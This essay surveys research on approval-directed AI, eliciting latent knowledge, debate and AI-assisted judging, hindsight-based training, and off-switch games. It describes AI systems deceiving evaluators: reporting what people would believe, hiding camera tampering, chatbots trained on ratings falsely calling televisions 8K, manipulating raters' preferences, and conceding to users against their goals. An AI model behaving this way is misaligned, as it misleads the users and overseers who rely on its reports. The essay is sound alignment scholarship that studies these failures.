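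The judge also has more to learn as the AI becomes more capable. A judge can easily learn all the information a simple scheduling program uses. But an AI that has read every paper in medicine and can forecast a treatment's effects decades ahead has far more information than any patient could absorb, even in a few years.

### The bridge that will probably hold

Even a judge who knows everything relevant can give ratings that lead Arthur to act badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates whichever action is actually best 1 and every other action 0, Arthur should expect crossing to score 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so it drives across.

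Christiano proposed two remedies. One is for Hugh's ratings to reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. A safe crossing might be worth 1, a collapse −1,000, and the detour 0.9 because it takes a little longer (these numbers are invented).

| How Hugh rates | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action in hindsight, 0 for the rest | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
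| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By the value of the outcome | Cross | 1 | −1,000 | −9.01 |
| | Detour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Arthur now takes the detour. With these values it would cross only if the chance of collapse were below about one in 10,000.

Hugh could rescale the second set of ratings to run from 0 for a collapse to 1 for a safe crossing. Crossing would then score 0.99, as before, and the detour would score 0.9999. His original mistake was rating a sensible precaution 0 whenever it turned out to be unnecessary. The detour is the right choice, but it scores only about 0.01 higher than crossing, so small errors in Arthur's predictions could reverse the order.

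The other remedy is for Hugh to give the top rating to the action that was best given what Arthur knew. The detour then gets a rating of 1 even if the bridge would have held, and crossing gets 1 only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. To rate this way, Hugh has to know how uncertain Arthur was. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies.

The same mistake would discourage an assistant from checking anything. Suppose the farmer thinks her two sites are equally likely to have water, so that the hydrologist's survey is worth its price. In hindsight the survey is never the best action, because anyone who knew where the water was would have drilled there and saved the money. A judge who rates the best action in hindsight 1 and the rest 0 will always give the survey 0, while drilling at either site would score 0.5 on average. An assistant that chose actions by predicting those ratings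 would always guess, and it would never ask her a question, since taking the right action without asking always looks better afterwards.

### When the judge can't learn what the AI knows

Christiano's argument requires a judge who can find out what the AI knows, and he later treated this as a separate research problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that runs a vault built to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted video. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one of them, a thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or someone might tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

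The AI must represent the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't predict so accurately what the camera would show. But Hugh could study the video for a year without seeing the tampering. If Arthur were running the vault, it would correctly predict that Hugh would approve.

One possible solution is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but people can mark its answers only in cases simple enough for them to be sure of the truth. Christiano and his co-authors pointed out that two different methods would get full marks in those cases. The AI could translate what it represents about the vault into human terms, or it could work out what a person would believe after watching the video and give that as its answer. The two methods give different answers only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when they most need an honest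 answer. If the people marking the answers sometimes make mistakes, the second method will score better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

An AI that used the second method could be worse for Hugh than a silent one. He would ask whether the diamond was safe, hear what he already believed, and approve with more confidence.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based on feedback is certain to produce an honest AI if the method depends only on how the AI behaves, even if every piece of feedback is correct. Roughly, an honest AI and one that predicts its evaluators' verdicts can behave identically wherever the evaluators give feedback, so the feedback gives no reason to prefer the honest one. The paper's example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Its developers can check its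 answers about temperature, rainfall and wind against the reports, but they can't check its answers about whether the sun was shining, because nobody measured that.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest AI. Training might still produce one, though the proof does not establish how often. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu published their report, hopes to detect when an AI's output looks good for the wrong reasons. But nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's 2026 overview from the center.

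### Whether help makes people better judges

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a more direct approach, in which AI systems explain their proposals and other AI systems help a person assess the explanations. Christiano hopes, among other things, that an AI can explain an action nearly as well as it can choose one, and that a person with enough AI help can judge a proposal as if she were as smart as her helpers. Recent experiments have tested the more modest hope that AI help improves people's judgement at least somewhat.

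In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. In the main test, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy argued for a different statement, in three turns of up to 100 words.

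The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single copy of the model that argued for one statement, which could be true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no clear change. Comparing these changes somewhat overstates the advantage of debate, because the debate group started ten points lower. That group finished about nine points ahead, but its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

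Combining judges helped more. When the researchers pooled individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident. If the imagined Hugh is one person reading one debate, Arthur will often be predicting a mistaken verdict.

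The form of an AI's help also affects how well people judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw the search results and quotations it had found, but not its conclusions, were right 73.3% of the time, a statistically significant gain over working alone. The gain was no longer statistically significant when people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict.

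People followed the fact-checker's verdict whether or not it was right. When the fact-checker was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict scored 86%, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When it was wrong, those who saw all three did worse than people working alone. Seeing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

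Showing people two opposing cases, a short form of debate, did not help in this experiment. The participants could search the web, so they may have had less to gain from a debate than the people judging unfamiliar technologies. Seeing evidence also stopped helping in a later round, once the participants had more practice, and in that round seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two more studies of simple ways to help people judge a model's answers, and the assisted groups did no better overall than people who just consulted the model.

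These results bear on what "considered at length" should mean. If the imagined Hugh reads Arthur's recommendation before rating it, his approval may partly reflect Arthur's opinion. He would judge more independently if he saw the evidence first and the recommendation later, or not at all. But all these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so none tested a case like the vault, where the AI has information that people can't find by ordinary means.

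### Predicting how someone would deliberate

Arthur also needs an accurate picture of how Hugh thinks. Wei Dai pointed out that an approval-directed AI has to learn what it means to consider something at length, and has to start with a correct model of the person as he is now. The farmer might want to sleep on a decision, talk to her brother and ignore anyone selling drilling equipment. An assistant that imagined her alone with a spreadsheet could perfectly predict what she would decide that way and still get her actual verdict wrong. She would not notice the error directly, because she never goes through the deliberation.

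One reply to Wei Dai was that approval-direction fails gracefully: if Arthur's picture of Hugh is slightly wrong, Arthur will be less useful but won't work against him. Christiano similarly claimed that if Hugh were apathetic and would rate actions only superficially, Arthur would work half-heartedly and Hugh would soon notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it.

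This is more convincing when Arthur chooses among a few ordinary actions than when it searches through many. Suppose 1,000 actions all deserve a rating of 0.5, and Arthur's estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action that looks best will have an estimated rating of about 0.82, only because Arthur overestimated it the most. That does no harm if the actions are equally good, but if a few are disastrous and Arthur is especially bad at predicting Hugh's opinion of unusual actions, a wide search may find the disastrous ones. Christiano saw a version of this danger, in which Arthur finds actions that Hugh would rate highly only because Hugh misunderstood them. Christiano hoped to avoid it by making the search itself approval-directed, so that Arthur would look for such actions only if Hugh approved of looking.

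*Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, a sympathetic reassessment from 2026, explains why a real person can't do the rating. An AI might have to evaluate billions of plans, many of them in terms no human understands, so it needs a learned substitute for Hugh. The substitute's judgements may come to differ from his, and it is also limited by what he knows. If the AI is inventing a new kind of nanotechnology, a copy of Hugh's judgement would be little help in choosing between two ideas he has never heard of. The author suggests that people already use such substitutes. Somebody who admires an honest friend may refuse to tell a lie the friend would never discover, because the imagined friend disapproves. A commenter objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it.

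Some results on debate show how a substitute can differ from the people it represents. Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges and told each one to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given a false belief, it chose the correct statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Across both kinds of belief, its accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, while human judges with a similar mix of beliefs improved by 16 points. If Arthur used this model to imagine a mistaken Hugh, it would probably expect him to be more stubborn than he is. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the human group, improving from 50.3% to 60.1%. The researchers gave the models beliefs to act out and did not train them to predict particular people, so a substitute built for that purpose might do better.

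A substitute can also be more accurate than the person. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared people judging claims about COVID-19 with AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs. After debates, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%. Somebody who only wants the truth would prefer the AI judges, but their higher score means that they did not reproduce what the people they imitated would have said, even after hearing both sides.

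Christiano suggested that in high-stakes settings Arthur should sometimes have to consult the real Hugh, even when it correctly predicts his answer. An AI that misunderstands Hugh can't detect its own error, so a rule to ask only when unsure would miss the worst cases. Regular consultation would reveal some of these errors, although the real Hugh would usually answer after a few minutes' thought rather than a month's.

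Developers therefore have to train on hurried ratings and hope the AI can infer the careful ones. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried this with a small language model. They trained it to say whether a user's one-digit addition was correct, but also rewarded it for agreeing with wrong sums. Each prompt included a label for how easily the imagined evaluator could be swayed, and the reward for wrongly agreeing varied to match. After training, they gave the model a label that hadn't appeared in training, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. The model accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

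The method worked well in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels describing the slant, then asked for unbiased ones. The model gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels and 82% before any of this training. In both experiments, the model had good reason to know what the better evaluator would want, because it had already learned about arithmetic and balanced writing elsewhere. It has much less information about what Hugh would want after thinking for a month about a decision he has never faced.

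### When thinking changes the judge

Christiano worried that a person who thought for a very long time might reach surprising conclusions. Long thought, or the discovery that he was inside a thought experiment, might make Hugh care less about the real world or convince him that he was living in a simulation. Christiano's solution was to give Hugh only a few hours to think, perhaps at his desk under completely normal conditions. Hugh's judgment would also be easier to predict, because he would have less time for unexpected lines of thought.

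Hugh may need much longer than a few hours to learn what Arthur knows. If he stops early, he judges a complicated plan without understanding it, but after years of study he may understand the plan and no longer want what he wanted at the start. Christiano acknowledged a related problem with training on real deliberation. People might have about a week to work with AI assistants, and he considered it an open question whether that would leave them well enough informed. An afternoon is probably enough for the farmer's well. But if a medical treatment takes a specialist ten years to understand, there may be no period long enough for a person to understand it and short enough that they still want the same things, unless AI assistants can shorten the explanation without distorting it.

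Arthur's own actions can change Hugh too. Suppose Hugh normally rates action Y 0.6 and action X 0.5, but doing X would put him in such a good mood that he would raise all his ratings by 0.2, giving Y 0.8 and X 0.7. An AI that maximized the score it received would do X, because it would get 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur compares both actions as rated by Hugh in the same mood, so it does Y whichever mood Hugh is in. Christiano used this example to explain why Arthur has no built-in incentive to manipulate the ratings.

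The protection is weaker if the manipulation would also reverse Hugh's preferences. Suppose Arthur could show him an argument that would convert him to an alien set of values. Hugh now rates leaving him alone 0.9 and showing him the argument 0.1, but the converted Hugh would swap the two ratings. If Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards, the expected rating of each action depends on how likely Arthur thinks it is to convert him. Showing him the argument scores higher once that probability exceeds 50%, so Arthur's expectation that it will manipulate Hugh can be self-fulfilling. Christiano accepted that this could happen and suggested defining each rating as the one Hugh would give if the action had not taken place, so that the converted Hugh's ratings would not count.

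That definition protects Hugh from changes he would reject if he saw them coming, but it does less about influence that looks harmless in advance. The daughter might approve of a first draft of the eulogy without foreseeing how much it would shape her view of the speech. In its overview, the Alignment Research Center treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem, and says it has spent very little time on the problem recently.

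## Training on ratings given before the outcome is known

Ordinary training can reward an assistant for making its user expect a good result, because people usually judge its answers before acting on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

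e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

so an answer that leads by one point should win about 73% of comparisons. A training algorithm then adjusts the assistant to produce answers with higher scores, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Another method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the assistant from the raters' choices without a separate reward model. Under either method, the assistant becomes more likely to give answers like those the raters preferred.

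Advice is harder to judge than a summary, which a rater can check against the original, because the value of advice depends on what happens after someone takes it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished course of action by how they expect it to continue. Their ratings therefore contain a forecast, and much of the information behind that forecast often comes from the assistant.

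Suppose the farmer rates her assistant by how much she expects to earn from her well. The borehole records make it about 93% likely that the water is at site B. If the assistant tells her this, she expects to earn about 930. If it says the water is certain to be at site B and she believes it, she expects 1,000 and gives a higher rating, although the well will still earn about 930 on average. If it says the water is certain to be at site A and she believes that, she also expects 1,000, but a well there will earn only about 70 on average. Her ratings reward the assistant for sounding sure, whichever site it picks.

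Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *RLHS* that small language models do learn to exaggerate in this way. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

To describe the problem exactly, Liang and colleagues separated what a user expects from what is likely to happen. Let s stand for the state of the world after the conversation, including facts the user doesn't know. Let z stand for her state of mind and θ for her preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the benefit she can expect over time if the world is in state s and she acts as her state of mind leads her to. The two values are averages of this quantity:

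Foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from the user's own beliefs, b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from a simulator's predictions, P(s)

A foresight rating is a customer's judgement of the help before she learns how things turned out, and a hindsight rating is her judgement afterwards. Her beliefs about a television affect both the foresight and hindsight values by influencing whether she buys it, but only the foresight value treats what she expects to find in the box as the outcome.

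For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only set on sale has the lower 4K resolution. Buying a suitable set at the lowest price is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and leaving the shop is worth 0. A chatbot tells her the set is 8K, and she is 95% sure of this, so she buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90. If the simulator has the correct resolution, the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot had told her the truth, she would have left, and both values would have been 0. Training therefore favours the lie if it uses foresight ratings and the truth if it uses hindsight ratings.

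### Buying an 8K television

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop that works much like this. It sold ten kinds of product, and each customer chose among three options or bought nothing. Every option had a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list of features, but the customer had to ask about them. Some features were listed only as "not specified". Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price.

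The researchers scored each customer's decision on a measure they called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If two dishwashers had the required adjustable racks and cost $770 and $950, buying the cheaper one would score 1 and the more expensive one 0.81.

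Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customers in place of people. It talked to the chatbots of two competing shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop that had served it better. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons for each task to train smaller Llama models as chatbots. Under ordinary training, the simulated customer compared the shops before it was told anything about the purchase. Under hindsight training, it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

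Ordinary training raised customers' satisfaction but made their purchases worse. In one version of the experiment, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71, so those customers would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training brought satisfaction to only 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. The researchers found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

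In one conversation, a customer asked for an 8K television, but none of the three sets was 8K. The ordinarily trained chatbot said that two of them were, while the hindsight-trained chatbot said that none were. The second answer might lose the sale, but it spares the customer a useless purchase.

Training in the shop also affected the models' answers on other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, which neither kind of training had included, the original Llama-3-8B model averaged 0.44. It scored 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training.

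The researchers then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people talked to each chatbot. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everybody rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers used returns to measure regret.

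| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings of the two chatbots were so close that a company comparing them by asking customers at the end of each chat would have had no reason to prefer the one that served customers better. Among people who used the ordinarily trained chatbot, immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility. They did correlate with it among people who used the other chatbot, presumably because satisfied customers had more often heard the truth.

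The differences in the last three rows are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study provides less evidence about the chatbots than a sample of 200 people suggests. The researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so participants in the same scenario were judging much the same text. This makes the study closer to a test of ten conversations per chatbot than of a hundred.

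### Why a flawed simulator can still help

Waiting for raters to experience the consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes cruel, so Liang and colleagues simulated those consequences. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot said. For example, the simulated television has the same features even if the chatbot convinces the customer of a false claim about it.

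Suppose the simulator reports the wrong resolution 20% of the time, at random, and the customer buys whatever the chatbot recommends. Recommending a suitable set at the best price scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 on average, and recommending an unsuitable one scores −0.6. The errors shrink the gap between good and bad advice, but good advice still scores higher as long as the simulator is wrong less than half the time. A trusting customer would give both sets the same foresight rating.

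The experiments support this. In one version, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 when the researchers replaced the large simulator with the same small model they were training as the chatbot. That drop is modest, given that ordinary training produced a utility of −0.71.

Errors that always favour the same kind of product are more dangerous. If the simulator wrongly treats every set from one manufacturer as 8K, a chatbot can get higher ratings by recommending that manufacturer, and more training will strengthen the habit. Such errors had little chance to arise in the simulated shop, because a television's resolution is fixed before anyone buys it, but a simulator for the farmer would need accurate information about where the water is.

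It would also have to look far enough ahead. Suppose each later period counts γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit in any period varies by at most R. Liang and colleagues proved that if the rater sees only N periods, the comparison between two ways of helping can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 periods and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is about 60 after 50 periods. A buyer finds out about the resolution on the first evening, but it may take years to find out whether career advice was good, and a simulator is least reliable about distant years.

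### Lying, guessing and leaving things out

The chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, and they sometimes made mistakes that can't have been part of a sales strategy. One list didn't give a television's resolution, but the ordinarily trained chatbot recommended that television as the cheapest 8K set. It also said another set had HDR, a feature that improves contrast, although the list said it didn't and the customer hadn't asked. The claim about resolution led to a sale, but the claim about HDR may have been careless. The experiments don't distinguish deliberate falsehood from guessing or misreading, and a customer who can't see the list will reward all three.

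Incompetence can't explain the whole result, because utility got worse as ordinary training continued. A newer model would read the list more reliably, but training on foresight ratings would still reward it for exaggerating. The experiment didn't test how much newer models would learn to exaggerate from the mix of training signals companies now use.

Hindsight ratings also depend on how much the rater finds out. In the dishwasher example, the hindsight-trained chatbot told a customer that only the $950 model had adjustable racks. She bought it and could later confirm that its racks were adjustable, but she didn't find out that a $770 model had them too. Liang and colleagues recognised this weakness, and in their fullest version of hindsight the rater sees the facts about every option, which real customers rarely learn.

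The researchers checked their simulated customers against real ones in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. The model preferred the same shop as the majority of people in all ten, and 95% of its purchasing decisions matched theirs. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of only 74% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

The researchers had also told every participant what to want, so the experiment shows how training can serve or frustrate an informed preference when the person doesn't know about a product's features. It doesn't cover people whose wishes change or take shape as they talk to the assistant, like the daughter writing her father's eulogy. It also involves little luck. When good advice can turn out badly by chance, raters need to consider what the assistant knew when it gave the advice.

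### What people think after using the advice

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, used a browser extension to ask people outside the laboratory to rate the same help twice. The extension asked for the first rating after a conversation with a chatbot on a topic such as travel or shopping. If the user later opened an email that closely matched the conversation, such as a hotel confirmation, the extension showed the conversation again and asked for a new rating.

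Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32, and their rating of its accuracy in 23 cases, lowering it in 20. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another raised a rating after reading research papers on the subject.

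The direction fits the result from the shop, but eight people is a very small sample, and more than two thirds of the conversations concerned homework. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be after a standard correction for testing five qualities. A matching email doesn't prove that the user had acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was.

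Repeated use can change ratings too. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to them changed mainly with repeated exposure, rather than with whether it had personal information about them. A rating on the fifth day may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the chatbot.

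Researchers can measure how users are doing instead of relying on their opinions of the AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed suggestions about their hobbies. More than 60% of people followed personal advice even when an automated assessment had classed it as high-stakes.

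The advice produced no detectable gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Well-being was slightly lower in the advice group immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed personal advice improved more than those who ignored it, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Taking any suggestion may do people good, or people who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

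This result gives only limited support to the case against ordinary training, because the trial didn't compare models with different training and everyone in it used a chatbot. A person might also get exactly the help they wanted, such as a better way to ask for a pay rise, without becoming measurably happier within three weeks. The trial does show that people's willingness to follow advice is weak evidence that the advice benefits them. It provides little evidence about newer models, or about unfiltered advice, since the researchers screened out potentially harmful replies.

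Sometimes a user states both a long-term goal and a conflicting wish, and the assistant has no hidden fact to reveal. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, wrote 250 such scenarios with the help of a language model. In one, a person wants to avoid injury but would rather do extreme workouts than build up gradually. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B argued for the long-term goal, and another played the user and pushed back for ten rounds. A separate model judged each reply.

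The assistant sided with the immediate preference more often as the argument continued, and the researchers estimated that each round multiplied the odds of this by about 1.4. It also did so more often when the simulated user argued from invented personal experience, but simply giving it the user's background made no clear difference. In a separate test of single answers to personal questions, adding a description of the user made eight of nine models more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem, so personal information does not always make models more compliant.

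Kelley and Riedl's benchmark treats the long-term goal as the right target, but a real person who had argued ten times for the harder workout might have decided to accept the risk. The users were simulated, so nobody got injured or later regretted giving up. The experiment also didn't vary how the model was trained, so it can't show whether raters' preference for agreement caused the concessions.

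### Training for long-term benefit

In August 2026, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that AI companies offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the assistant says the other person is probably just busy. That may be true, and a rater who saw only one exchange would probably like the answer. But over several weeks, such answers can keep the user from looking honestly at the relationship, and ratings of single exchanges don't capture that harm.

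The most direct remedy is to compare whole conversations by whether users later regretted them, but this would require a lot of data. Suppose a change to the assistant reduces the share of users with regrets from 30% to 28%. A company would need about 8,000 follow-ups for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Even then, it would know only that one version did better overall, not which of the assistant's many answers made the difference.

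Anderson and colleagues also suggest signals that are easier to collect. Developers could score single answers for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's point of view, once research has confirmed that those qualities lead to better outcomes. They could also train a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation, and use its predictions to reward the assistant before the conversation ends.

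Such a predictor can reintroduce the fault in foresight ratings. It bases its forecast on the conversation, so an assistant trained only on the forecast may learn to produce conversations that look promising. Liang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the chatbot's words out of the simulator's predictions about the product. Anderson and colleagues mention another safeguard, potential-based shaping. If an answer raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, the assistant gets a reward of 0.1 immediately, but an adjustment at the end cancels everything it gained this way. The predictions then speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most reward overall, but somebody still has to measure the real outcome.

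Waiting longer doesn't guarantee a better measure. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, November 2026) recounts the history of recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on video sites and social media. Early ones maximised clicks and views. When companies saw that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, many turned to longer-term measures, but these mostly recorded whether people kept coming back, which people with a compulsive habit also do.

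Denton and colleagues want developers to consider how repeated use affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. They cite evidence of both benefits and harms in each area. An assistant that completes a student's exercises saves time but may leave the student less able to do them alone. They don't offer a finished training method. They note that long studies are hard to run on a large scale, and that a change in someone's life is hard to trace to a particular model behaviour when so much else affects it.

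Someone also has to define benefit. In the simulated shop this was easy, because the researchers had decided what each customer needed. For personal advice, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, including one on satisfaction with life, and measures suited to the particular decision. These measures can conflict. Suppose a man asks whether he should leave a good job to care for his sick mother. If he does, he may be exhausted and less satisfied with his life three months later, yet certain that he chose rightly. Training would then favour advice to stay in the job if it used life satisfaction, and advice to leave if it used later regret.

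A regret measure is closer to the man's informed preference, since he judges the decision by his own standards after learning what it involved. A well-being questionnaire is closer to what Gabriel called interests, meaning what is good for a person whether or not they would choose it. A developer who replaces immediate ratings with well-being scores therefore changes the assistant's aim as well as when the measurement is taken. Neither score includes what happens to his mother unless the developer decides to count her. Denton and colleagues ask developers to say whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values.

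Anderson and colleagues answer the worry about imposed values mainly by giving users a choice. A user could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that helps them think, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any objection, and the user could overrule it or change the mode. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. The company also still decides what the coach is trained to count as success, so Anderson and colleagues want companies to publish what each mode optimises and how they test it.

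## When to obey, warn, ask or act differently

An assistant that expects a request to turn out badly can carry it out anyway, warn the person, ask a question or do something else. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple version of this choice, in which a robot is trying to do what is best for a person. A particular action is worth some amount U to her, which she knows and the robot doesn't, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

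If she always chooses correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, even if the robot is nearly sure that the action is good for her.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a perfect judge, only the good action goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs with probability e, she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one, and waiting is worth

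0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worse than acting once e exceeds 0.4. If the person is guessing, e is 0.5 and waiting is worth only 1, so the robot does better to act without her. The threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. Because the possible gain and loss are the same size, the decision should go to the person or the robot, whichever is less likely to be wrong.

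*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the person to err at different rates on good and bad proposals, which matters when people approve requests without reading them. If someone approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If she never refuses a good action and catches 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, waiting is worth about 2.5. Careless approval is therefore a weak safeguard, but as long as asking has no downside, it gives the robot no reason to bypass her, whereas mistaken refusals do.

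### Judging what one cannot see

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. This assumption is reasonable for mistakes about tastes, since people order the wrong sandwich more often than they buy the wrong house, but it fits poorly when the person lacks facts. A farmer with no evidence about where the water is will pick the wrong site half the time whether the well is worth 100 or 100,000, unless the higher stakes lead her to pay for a survey.

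Their example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not have a big red off switch. A generally competent adult who has to approve a plan she can't evaluate may be no better a judge of it, even though she would understand it if somebody explained it.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) changed the game so that each side can know something the other doesn't. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows which version its deletion program suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

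| Her system | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for the user's approval without telling her which program it has, her best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If it runs the old program without asking and waits only when it has the new one, the average is 1.75. They therefore do better when the assistant sometimes acts without her, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant has the same goals as she does.

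They do better still if the assistant can tell her which program it has. She then runs it only when it matches her system, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. But when only a limited message is possible, adding it can make the assistant defer less often. So an assistant that can explain what it knows has a much weaker case for acting alone than one that can only ask for a yes or no.

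### Whose estimate is it?

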